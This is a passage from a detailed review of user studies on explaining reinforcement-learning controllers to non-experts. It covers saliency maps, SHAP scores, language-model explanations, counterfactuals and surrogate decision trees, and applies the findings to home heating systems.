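The experiment had no group without explanations. People also saw the same questions twice, so some of the improvement may come from practice, though this applies equally to all four formats. More importantly, the car's rules were a tree with only three levels, which Tambwekar and Gombolay took from a collection of rules that people had specified. The explanations were therefore completely accurate and short enough to follow step by step. A tree that small would usually imitate a neural network imperfectly, so people who followed it correctly could still make wrong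 predictions.

### Choosing the better controller

Huber, Weitz and André (2021) tested saliency maps on 133 people recruited online, using three controllers for the game Pac-Man. One had trained on the normal score, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. People watched short videos of the controllers with the score blacked out.

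Half of the participants saw videos of randomly chosen moments of play, and the other half saw videos of moments that the software had selected as important. A moment counted as important if the controller's Q-value for its best action was much higher than for its second-best. Within each half, some people also saw a green saliency map over the picture. This design separates the effect of the maps from the effect of selecting important moments.

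In one task, people picked which of two controllers should play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents for choosing the one that scored more points. In another, they named the objects that mattered most to each controller, and the researchers gave points for correct objects and took points away for wrong ones. The averages were:

| What people saw | Better controller chosen | Score for naming objects |
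|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random moments with saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| Important moments | 70% | 2.5 |
| Important moments with saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

People who saw random moments without maps did little better than a coin toss at picking the controller. Showing important moments instead raised success significantly, and also helped people name objects, with or without maps. The maps made no significant difference to either task. The rise from 54% to 65% might be real (p = 0.062), and people who saw maps over important moments described the controllers' strategies somewhat better (p = 0.088), but the trial was too small to settle either point.

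The results were weak partly because people mostly ignored the maps. Fewer than one in three of their justifications for answers about strategy mentioned the green areas, and even fewer did in the other task. In pilot studies, some people misread the maps and thought a controller was good because its attention was spread over the screen, when it had not yet learned what was important. The maps also barely distinguished between some of the controller's possible actions.

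Training in AI may help people use such maps. Among the 19 participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those who saw maps picked the better controller more often than those who did not. Each group had only four or five of these participants, so Huber and colleagues did not test the difference. They conclude that raw saliency maps may be more useful for debugging than for end users, which is plausible but based on very few people.

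### Recognising what a controller is trying to do

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, set 100 people recruited online a related task with a clearer right answer. They trained four controllers for Ms. Pac-Man, one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. Each participant saw a situation with an explanation of one controller's behaviour and had to say which of the four goals it had. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

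| Explanation | Goals identified | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the controller in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People did no better with the saliency map than they would have by guessing, which would give 25%. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about it, and about 24% of those were right. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. For example, many people thought the controller's goal was to eat dots when it was to lose a life. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume a controller looks at the same things they would if they had its goal.

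The test puts the saliency map and the sentence about the next action at a disadvantage, because neither contains direct information about a long-term goal. But a householder might use a SHAP chart in the same way. Someone who sees a high score for the hour feature at five in the morning may try to infer the heating controller's goal, and people are evidently poor at that kind of inference.

The ratings do not show which explanation works. People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, although they identified nearly twice as many goals with the video. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but it came second in accuracy. However, it mainly helped people recognise the controller whose goal was to lose a life, because only that controller forecast negative rewards and people could identify it from the sign alone.

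The researchers asked participants about their AI training but did not screen for it, and no personal characteristic predicted accuracy well. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, so clearer instructions might improve the results.

### The nearest test of SHAP scores

A saliency map is a set of feature scores, but it looks different from a bar chart with named readings and numbers. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) measured how well people given SHAP values for a learned controller predicted events. The controller played MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game in which two sides gather resources, produce units and attack each other.

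The researchers used SHAP values as the comparison condition for their own method, which draws arrows between quantities, such as the number of barracks and the number of enemy units, to show how one affects another. Participants saw a state of the game and answered a multiple-choice question about what would happen a few steps later. They could look back at earlier states only when they had the SHAP values. Each person took part in both conditions, with different questions in each.

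Participants got four out of eight questions right with SHAP and all eight right with the arrows. There were only eight participants, so each apparently answered one question per condition. In that case, four people did better with the arrows and none did better with SHAP. If the two methods were equally good, all four differences would favor the same method one time in eight, so this is weak evidence that the arrows work better. Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and say it was not designed for statistical comparisons.

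The question also suits the arrows better, since they describe how the game develops, while a SHAP value divides up a single output. The study had no condition without explanations, so SHAP may have helped, had no effect or made participants do worse. All eight participants had played strategy games for more than seven years, so they were domain experts, not lay users. The researchers recruited them through a mailing list for graduate students and selected them for their gaming experience, so some may also have known machine learning.

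Another recent study, *ReShap*, computes SHAP scores for game controllers but doesn't test them on people. Its 50 participants saw a decision tree that imitates the controller and were asked to work out the tree's action. They could answer correctly even where the tree and the original controller disagree.

### Overriding a controller and working with it

People who override a real controller have to accept the consequences, unlike people who predict a move in a game. Researchers can measure such decisions in medical simulations. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used the AI Clinician, a system trained by reinforcement learning on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The system suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

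For half of the 24 patient cases, experts deliberately varied how closely the suggested doses matched what doctors had prescribed. A doctor who prescribes the suggested dose might have chosen it anyway. To show that advice influenced a decision, researchers therefore need cases where it differs from normal practice, and they need to know what people would have done without it. Similarly, if a heating controller recommends closing the windows on a freezing night, agreement doesn't show that the explanation had an effect, because people might have closed them anyway.

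A trial of whether people override advice also needs to include some bad advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors examined six simulated patients with sepsis and were asked what to prescribe for the next hour. The researchers had first tested the cases on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the ratings of what was safe and unsafe. Without such a check, a trial could count people as wrong for overriding advice that most experts would also reject.

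Even experts may not know the right answer when a controller does something unusual. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes this as a dilemma for systems trained by reinforcement learning. Because these systems are supposed to improve on current practice, some of their best and some of their worst recommendations will look odd. An explanation would be most valuable here if it helped people tell the good recommendations from the bad. In a simulated house, researchers can find the right answer by running both choices and comparing comfort and energy use over the following days.

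When people and controllers work as a team, the obvious way to test explanations is to measure how well the team does the shared task. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared teams with and without explanations and found that their best scores were about the same. Scores improved 2.4 times as fast with spoken explanations as with none, but the differences in the rate of improvement were not statistically significant (p = 0.151). With only 38 results, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. If the faster learning is real, explanations may be most useful in the first weeks with a new controller. The paper also cites earlier work in which explanations made experts perform worse, possibly because they interfered with what the experts had already worked out.

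### From games to thermostats and vehicles

Some of the difficulties in these trials come from the display and would not arise with a thermostat. A saliency map over a video changes several times a second, which Huber and colleagues think made it hard to follow. A heating controller decides every half hour, and a householder can study a chart for as long as they like. Named readings such as "direct sun" are also easier to talk about than a green patch on a screen. The game in Anderson and colleagues' experiment is the closest match in these respects, because its maps scored named properties such as health and size, and people had at least eight minutes for each turn.

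People can also misunderstand what numbers measure, as some readers of SHAP charts for other models did. The poor results with saliency maps don't show that SHAP charts for controllers would fail, but they aren't a reason to expect SHAP charts to do better.

Overload probably does carry over. People struggled with a few maps and bars for four possible attacks, whereas a full explanation of one decision in the Madrid house has 272 scores. A manufacturer would have to choose a few to show, and that choice could matter more than the scores. In the Pac-Man trial, which moments people saw mattered more than whether they saw the maps. For heating, a householder might learn more from a summary of a few informative days, such as the first frost and a sunny day in March, than from a chart for every half hour.

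Ratings could well be misleading for heating too. They were a poor guide to performance in the Ms. Pac-Man survey, in the driving experiment and with SHAP charts for loan decisions. Ratings and performance agreed in one task of Huber and colleagues' trial, where the important moments helped people name the right objects and people were also more satisfied with them. But nobody can know in advance whether the two will agree. A heating company that surveys its customers about a new explanation screen will learn whether they like it, but it would be unwise to infer that they now use the heating better.

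Heating is harder to learn about than these games. A player sees the result of an attack at once, but a heated floor takes hours to respond, and by then the weather has changed. Most householders also have beliefs about how their thermostat works, whereas people come to Pac-Man with few firm beliefs about its controller. Because householders pay the bills and feel the cold, they may try harder than someone who earns 10 cents for a correct answer, or they may be less willing to leave the controller alone.

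The results apply even less directly to vehicles. People in the driving experiment could watch clips and consult the rules before they answered, but a passenger deciding whether to take the wheel may have only a few seconds. A bar chart is unlikely to help in that time. It could be useful before a journey, to teach someone when the car tends to brake late, or after an incident, to show an investigator which readings influenced the braking. Each of these tasks would need its own trial.

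None of these trials gave lay users SHAP or LIME scores for a learned controller and then measured a decision, and none tested what happens when the scores are false. A trial could show some people correct scores and others scores from a different state, then compare how often each group overrides the controller. If the rates were equal, the scores would not be influencing the decision, even if people liked the chart. If people with false scores made worse decisions, that would at least show that they were using the scores.

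The trials are also short. The Ms. Pac-Man survey took about 14 minutes, the driving experiment about 18, and the strategy-game sessions two hours. A household uses its controller for years, and people may learn to read a chart with practice, or stop looking at it after a week. To find out, researchers could install the same controller in a number of homes, show the scores to half of them, and record thermostat changes and energy use over a winter. A trial in the simulated house should come first, because it needs no installation and can test in an afternoon faults that a real house might not have for years.

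## Rewriting or replacing the scores for non-experts

No trial has shown that lay users can act on a SHAP chart for a controller, so a manufacturer may want to show them something else. The smallest change is to have a language model put the scores into sentences. A bigger one is to drop the scores and tell people what would have made the controller act differently. The biggest is to explain a simpler model that imitates the controller. Each step relies less on feature scores but adds new ways for the explanation to be wrong.

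### Putting the scores into words

Meer, Hörmann and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management*, designed such a system for drones that use mobile-phone networks. A flying drone has a clear line to many base stations, so it tends to switch between them too often. A learned controller decides when to make a switch, or *handover*, based on the drone's position, the amount of data waiting in its buffer, the station it is using, and the strength and quality of nearby signals. Its median number of handovers was 12, compared with 75 for a conventional method with fixed settings.

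To explain a decision, the system gives a language model four kinds of information:

- the controller's output for each base station it could choose
- the readings
- the Deep SHAP scores
- details such as the drone's ID and the time

In Meer and colleagues' sample explanation, the controller switched because the new station's signal was 40% stronger, and the empty buffer meant little disruption to the drone's data. The explanation reads well but is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Buffer size and position had the largest scores overall, and signal strength scored much lower. A single decision can differ from the average, so this alone doesn't make the explanation wrong. But the paper also states that a controller that reads the buffer can postpone handovers when the buffer is empty and speed them up when it is full. An empty buffer should therefore count against a handover. An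 operator who saw only the explanation would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Meer and colleagues acknowledge that language models can invent things, and propose fixed sentence templates, confidence scores and corrections by operators as precautions. These are sensible, but the study didn't test the sentences for accuracy or show them to operators. A confidence score would also have to cover the SHAP scores, not just the wording.

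The heating example shows how a written explanation can repeat a mistake in the scores. The scores were +1.5 kW for the cold room, +0.5 kW for occupancy and −0.6 kW for the high price. Suppose a software error swaps the first two, as happened with the published scores for the simulated taxi. The language model will then write that the heating is on high mainly because someone is home, in a sentence as fluent as the correct one. The model cannot find the mistake because it has only the scores and cannot query the controller.

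A written explanation can also include claims that are not in the scores. Suppose a controller reduces power when the price is high, but has no price forecast and no plan to heat later. A language model might still explain the −0.6 kW by writing that the controller is waiting for a cheaper tariff, which is plausible because some heating controllers do wait. A householder who believed this might sit in a cold room expecting the heating to come on at nine.

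### How often language models get it wrong

*Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) measured such errors for two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Each prompt described the task and the effect of every action, then gave the state, the chosen action and a score for each reading. The scores came from integrated gradients, not SHAP. The researchers graded explanations for 15 states per task, scoring each from 0 to 2 for soundness and for fidelity. *Soundness* measures whether the explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the goal. *Fidelity* here measures whether the explanation mentions the readings with the highest scores.

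These are the average soundness grades for four of the seven language models:

| Language model | Pole on a cart | Spacecraft | Spacecraft, with self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.78 | 1.05 | 1.84 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 1.42 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

In the last column, the language model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own explanation, and the software kept the best-graded version. Extra training on example explanations helped the smallest model more, raising its spacecraft grade to 1.90. Such training could suit a manufacturer that wants to run a small model inside the heating system and keep household data at home.

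The models in the table date from 2024, and current ones would probably make few of these mistakes, since o1-preview already made none. However, better models do not fix two problems with the grades. A text that accurately repeats a wrong score gets full marks for fidelity. A text gets zero for soundness if it contradicts the controller's goal, for example by saying that the lander pushes left to get away from the landing pad. If a badly trained controller really did that, the true explanation would get zero, while a false but sensible one could get full marks. A more capable language model might be better at writing the false one.

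### Adding context for lay people and doctors

To explain a SHAP chart, a language model needs definitions of the chart's labels. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a software package that sends ChatGPT the scores and the chart, along with plain feature names, descriptions, units and the purpose of the model. The developer also chooses a language and whether the reader is an expert. Each prompt includes a warning that a prediction is not a diagnosis. It also defines the symbols on the chart, because in early tests ChatGPT had confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient.

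They tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests, age and sex. Five lay people and two doctors rated statements about how well they understood each kind of explanation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| Explanation | Lay people | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with plain ChatGPT text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart with contextual text | 3.28 | 4.2 |

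Text seems to have helped the lay people more than the doctors, who could already interpret the charts and wanted shorter explanations. But even with contextual text, the lay average was only slightly above the neutral rating of 3. With seven participants, one person's ratings could change these averages noticeably. Some participants also valued explanations in their own language, so translation may account for part of the benefit.

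The ratings measure perceived understanding, and nobody checked whether the participants had understood correctly. Lay people's rated confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 with the chart alone to 3.8 with contextual text, which is a good result only if they had in fact understood it. In the loan study, people who did no better than chance were also fairly confident.

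The sample text links a patient's high level of one liver enzyme to possible alcohol use, but the data contain nothing about drinking. A doctor would recognise this link as general medical knowledge, while a patient might think the model had detected drinking. Similarly, a text for a heated house could attribute a high humidity score to the family's long showers, although no sensor records them.

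For that reason, fixed sentences filled in by a program may be safer than free text when the message is simple. A program can produce "The cold room adds 1.5 kW compared with an empty home at its setpoint" without a language model. A language model is more useful for follow-up questions, if it can run the controller to answer them.

There is little evidence from real buildings. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning, published between 2023 and March 2026. They judged none ready for industry to adopt now, and only four had reached the pilot stage. They recommend trials of some limited uses under human supervision, including operator support that draws on equipment manuals and advisory screens for controllers that use physical models. Explaining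 a neural policy is harder because the language model has no physical equations to check its reasons against.

### Telling people what would have to change

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have had to be different for the controller to act differently. In the heating example, an occupant who wants to cut the power from 2.4 kW to the reference state's 1.0 kW can lower the setpoint by 1.4 degrees. When someone is home and the price is high, the controller sets the power to 0.4 kW plus 1 kW for each degree the room is below the setpoint, so reducing that gap from 2 degrees to 0.6 gives 1.0 kW.

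The occupant can't work this out from the scores alone. The Shapley value for temperature averages the controller's response in an occupied home with its weaker response in an empty one, so it underestimates the effect of lowering the setpoint while someone is home. An occupant would naturally divide the 1.5 kW for temperature by the 2 degrees, get 0.75 kW per degree, and lower the setpoint by almost 1.9 degrees to save 1.4 kW. The heating would then drop to about 0.5 kW, which is a larger cut than intended.

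A program can find a counterfactual in four steps:

1. Ask which action the reader wanted.
2. List what the reader could change, and by how much.
3. Search for the smallest change that produces the action.
4. Run the controller on the changed state to confirm the result.

In symbols, it looks for the state s′ that solves

$$\min_{s' \in R(s)} D(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') = a^*$$

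Here, s is the current state, R(s) is the set of states the reader could bring about, D measures the size of the change, π is the policy, and a* is the action the reader wanted.

The last step gives counterfactuals an advantage over scores because it tests the claim directly on the controller. The second step matters most to a non-expert. The heating would use less power if the room were 1.4 degrees warmer or the setpoint 1.4 degrees lower, but warming the room takes energy and lowering the setpoint doesn't. The two changes have the same effect in the formula for power because it uses only the gap between room temperature and setpoint.

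There may also be several answers. The occupant could go out and lower the setpoint by 0.8 degrees, which also gives 1.0 kW. Whether that is a smaller change depends on how much weight D gives to leaving the house, and there is no mathematical way to set that weight for a family. Waiting for a lower price would have the opposite effect, because the controller would then set the power to 3.0 kW.

A counterfactual for one decision also leaves out the effects later in the night. Lowering the setpoint cuts the power now, but only a simulation of the house can predict whether the bedroom will be too cold by morning. With slow underfloor heating, the software should show the predicted temperature next to the suggested change.

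### Showing the situation that would have worked

People sometimes want to know why a controller failed rather than how to get a different action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, use counterfactual pictures to explain failures. Their controller learns with the help of a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. They added a second network, trained on the same records in reverse order, that predicts the earlier state from a later one and the action between them.

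When someone asks why the controller didn't take a certain action, the world model predicts the state that action would have led to. The reverse model then predicts which state should have come before that one. The software shows this earlier state as a picture next to what the controller actually observed.

Singh and colleagues recruited 70 people online and showed them videos of a simulated robot that fails to make coffee. To keep people from relying on common sense, the recipes used strange ingredients such as lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the robot's surroundings. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a random guess would be right one time in 16. Everyone saw the video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw the generated pictures. These are the shares who found the cause:

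| What the researchers had changed | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. People with the pictures took about as long as the others and found the task less demanding. This is some of the best evidence that an explanation can help non-experts diagnose a learned controller, because the task had a right answer and the study included a group without the explanation.

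The task suited the pictures unusually well. The researchers deliberately trained each robot in surroundings that never changed, so the generated pictures resembled the original scene, and participants could find the change by comparing them with the new scene. An ordinary photograph of the original kitchen might have worked equally well, and testing a third group with one would show whether people need the reverse model. The researchers also took one of the snapshots at the moment when the robot first went wrong, and a user at home would have to find that moment without help.

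The pictures also increased people's trust, which may not be good, since the robot had failed in every video. Singh and colleagues hope that users will learn to control such a robot by changing its surroundings, but they didn't test this. Their method requires training a second network alongside the controller, so a building owner could not simply add it to a finished product.

A heating system could use a simpler version of the idea. If the controller has ordered the living-room valve open for two hours, a model of the house can predict the room temperature. Showing a householder this prediction next to the measured temperature could help them notice a stuck valve like those in Madrid, which no feature score would reveal.

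### Comparing two courses of action

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, explain actions by their consequences instead of the present readings. They divide the reward into sources, such as reaching a goal or falling down stairs, and train a separate network for each source c while the controller is learning:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^{\,c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

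The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so U measures how strongly a source of reward affects a state, whether the effect is good or bad. When a user asks why the controller didn't do something else, the software simulates both courses of action and compares each source's average influence along them. It then fills in a sentence saying, for example, that going down would pass through areas influenced by dangerous blue obstacles.

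In their trial, 81 people recruited online predicted whether a controller would take the upper or lower route through a small grid. The software rigged the first round so that everyone guessed wrong. After seeing the correct answer and, in three of the four groups, an explanation, people made two more predictions. These are the shares who got both right:

| Explanation | Both right |
|---|---|
| Sentence comparing the sources of reward | 86% |
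| Average expected reward for each route | 67% |
| Heat map of expected reward | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between the first group (18 of 21 people) and the group without explanations (11 of 20) was statistically significant. People rated the sentence highest on everything except trust, and 81% of those who saw it called it useful.

The sentence had an advantage because it named the dangerous objects, the one fact people needed, while the other two explanations gave only numbers or colours. A note saying "blue squares are dangerous" might have worked just as well, so the trial is better evidence for telling people which consequences matter than for this way of calculating them.

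The calculation is also only partly accurate. A simple combination of the networks' outputs predicted the controller's action in 72% of cases, and in 83% of cases where at least one source had a strong influence. The errors are likely due in part to the networks discounting future rewards much more heavily than the controller does. With the networks' discount factor of 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps 0.1% of its weight, compared with about 90% under the controller's factor of 0.99. A distant goal can therefore seem to have negligible influence even when the controller is pursuing it. Alabdulkarim and colleagues got a much closer match in a larger game, with an average error of about 3% in the controller's value estimates, but they report no trial with people in that game.

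The Madrid heating reward splits naturally into energy and comfort. A comparison could read, "Opening the valve now would keep the bedroom warmer but use more energy over the next six hours." This would show a householder the tradeoff behind the decision, which a score for outdoor temperature can't do. Phrases like "going up feels safer", which the grid study used, are best left out because people may conclude that a controller is cautious about dangers it has never encountered.

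### Explaining a simpler model

The remaining option is to explain a surrogate instead of the policy itself. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, combine a surrogate with a language model:

1. Train a decision tree to imitate the controller, using states that the controller visits and states that the tree itself reaches.
2. For the decision in question, follow the tree from its first test to the action.
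3. Give the language model these tests, the action, a description of the task and some example explanations.

The tree's tests help the language model avoid guessing the controller's strategy. In one simulation, an engineer and a medic search 20 rooms for trapped victims. One version of the engineer clears rubble as soon as it finds any, and another explores every room first. GPT-4 tended to assume the first strategy. In states where both strategies lead to the same action, GPT-4 correctly identified the exploring strategy in 90% of cases with the tests and in none without them. Giving it samples of the controller's past behaviour instead didn't help. Each figure comes from only 20 cases, but the gap is too large to be chance.

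This also shows how a language model can invent a plausible explanation. Clearing rubble is what a sensible rescuer would do, so the model attributed it to a controller that was doing something else. An explanation of a heating controller could make the same mistake by saying that it is running to save energy when it is running to dry out a damp room.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people they describe as university students. Participants watched the engineer or the medic, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with text based on the tree's tests than with no explanation, text based on samples of behaviour, or the tests simply written out as sentences. The odds of a correct answer were between 4 and 18 times as high, but the main text and the appendix differ on which figure belongs to which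 comparison. Explanations by a human expert gave similar results, although the trial was too small to establish that both kinds of explanation are equally good.

People's preferences again differed from their performance. They predicted worse with the text from samples of behaviour than with the text from the tree, but liked the two about equally. Some liked an explanation even though they recognised that it didn't fit the controller's strategy, because it could have been right for another controller.

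Participants also marked anything in the explanations that seemed false or illogical, but their marks had no significant relationship to the real errors. With 29 people, the test could have missed a modest ability to spot mistakes, but it would be unwise to rely on readers to catch them. The real errors also had no significant effect on predictions, possibly because many of them concerned details people didn't need. A wrong room number may not matter if the reader only needs to know that the engineer is exploring. However, a wrong valve in a heating explanation could send someone to the wrong room.

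### When the surrogate behaves differently

A surrogate can agree with the controller most of the time and still behave very differently, as *ReShap* shows. *ReShap* records the controller's states and actions over 1,000 episodes and fits three kinds of surrogate to them: a decision tree; logistic regression, which gives each action a probability; and linear regression, which predicts the action's number. It computes SHAP scores to describe the controller but doesn't use them to fit the surrogates.

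For the simulated lunar lander, these are the surrogates' returns as a percentage of the original controller's:

| Controller trained with | Tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

In the last row, the tree chose the same action as the controller in 78.0% of states but got less than half of the controller's return. Logistic regression matched the controller in only 73.0% of states but got almost twice the tree's return. A few wrong actions just before touchdown can ruin a landing, while many wrong actions high above the surface may do no harm. Mistakes can also take the lander into states that the original controller never visited, where the surrogate has had no training. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by also training the tree on states that it reaches.

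Because of this mismatch, *ReShap* treats return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for choosing a surrogate to replace the controller, but a return of 198.4% is a warning sign if the surrogate is meant to explain it. A surrogate that does twice as well must be choosing different actions in states that affect the return. If the simple model is better, the manufacturer should install it and explain that model instead. If the original controller stays in use, the software should check that the surrogate chooses the same action before showing its reasons. The DQN tree would fail that check in 22% of states, where its reasons would be for an action the controller didn't take.

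The published trees have at most three levels so that people can read them, but the results come from the full trees, so a three-level tree may not match the controller in 78.0% of states. A manufacturer has to test the exact tree that readers will see.

Non-experts can make sense of the lander's tree because it tests quantities such as vertical speed and rotation, but the tree for Ms. Pac-Man uses 16 unnamed image features. *ReShap* had Gemini 2.5 Pro explain one decision from the Ms. Pac-Man tree. According to the explanation, the controller chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold while features 7 and 11 were below theirs, which doesn't help a player. The explanation also describes the controller as highly certain in this state. This description is based on a figure of 99.7%, which measures how often the controller chose action 7 across the recorded states in that branch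 of the tree, not how certain it was.

The study with 50 people used this Ms. Pac-Man tree, but its published questions don't appear to match the published tree. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands. The tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and the worked example then compares features 7 and 11 with 1.97 and 20.08. Someone with only the printed values couldn't get past the first test. Unless participants saw a different tree or more values, their answers can't show whether they understood the tree. Even questions that matched the tree would have tested whether people can follow a flowchart, but an operator needs to know what the features mean.

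### Which format for which reader

The trials can't rank these formats against each other, because finding a moved object, choosing between two routes and predicting a rescuer's next move are different tasks. They do give some idea of what to try first in a heated house:

| Reader and task | Format to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Householder deciding whether to adjust the thermostat | The smallest change they could make, with the predicted room temperature | Run the controller and the house model with the change |
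| Householder or installer looking for a fault | Expected and measured temperatures side by side | Test the house model in unusual weather |
| Householder asking what the heating is trying to achieve | Energy and comfort compared for two actions | See whether the comparison favours the action the controller took |
| Heating engineer predicting the next command | A short text from a surrogate's tests | Show it only when surrogate and controller agree |
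| Heating engineer approving a controller before installation | A small tree with named readings | Measure agreement and return for that exact tree |
| Specialist debugging the policy | The original scores, with their reference data | Change the inputs and rerun the policy |

Householders probably need the first format most often, and it is one of the easiest to check. They could ask for it when they are about to adjust the thermostat, so they wouldn't have to read a message every half hour. The engineer's formats need more preparation, but a manufacturer can do most of it once for each controller and reuse the work in many houses.

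A language model can write the text for any of these formats. The numbers and the suggested action should come from running the controller or the house model, and the software can check the finished text against them before anyone reads it. That check would catch a wrong temperature or valve but not an invented reason for the controller's action, so the safest texts leave out reasons that nobody has tested.
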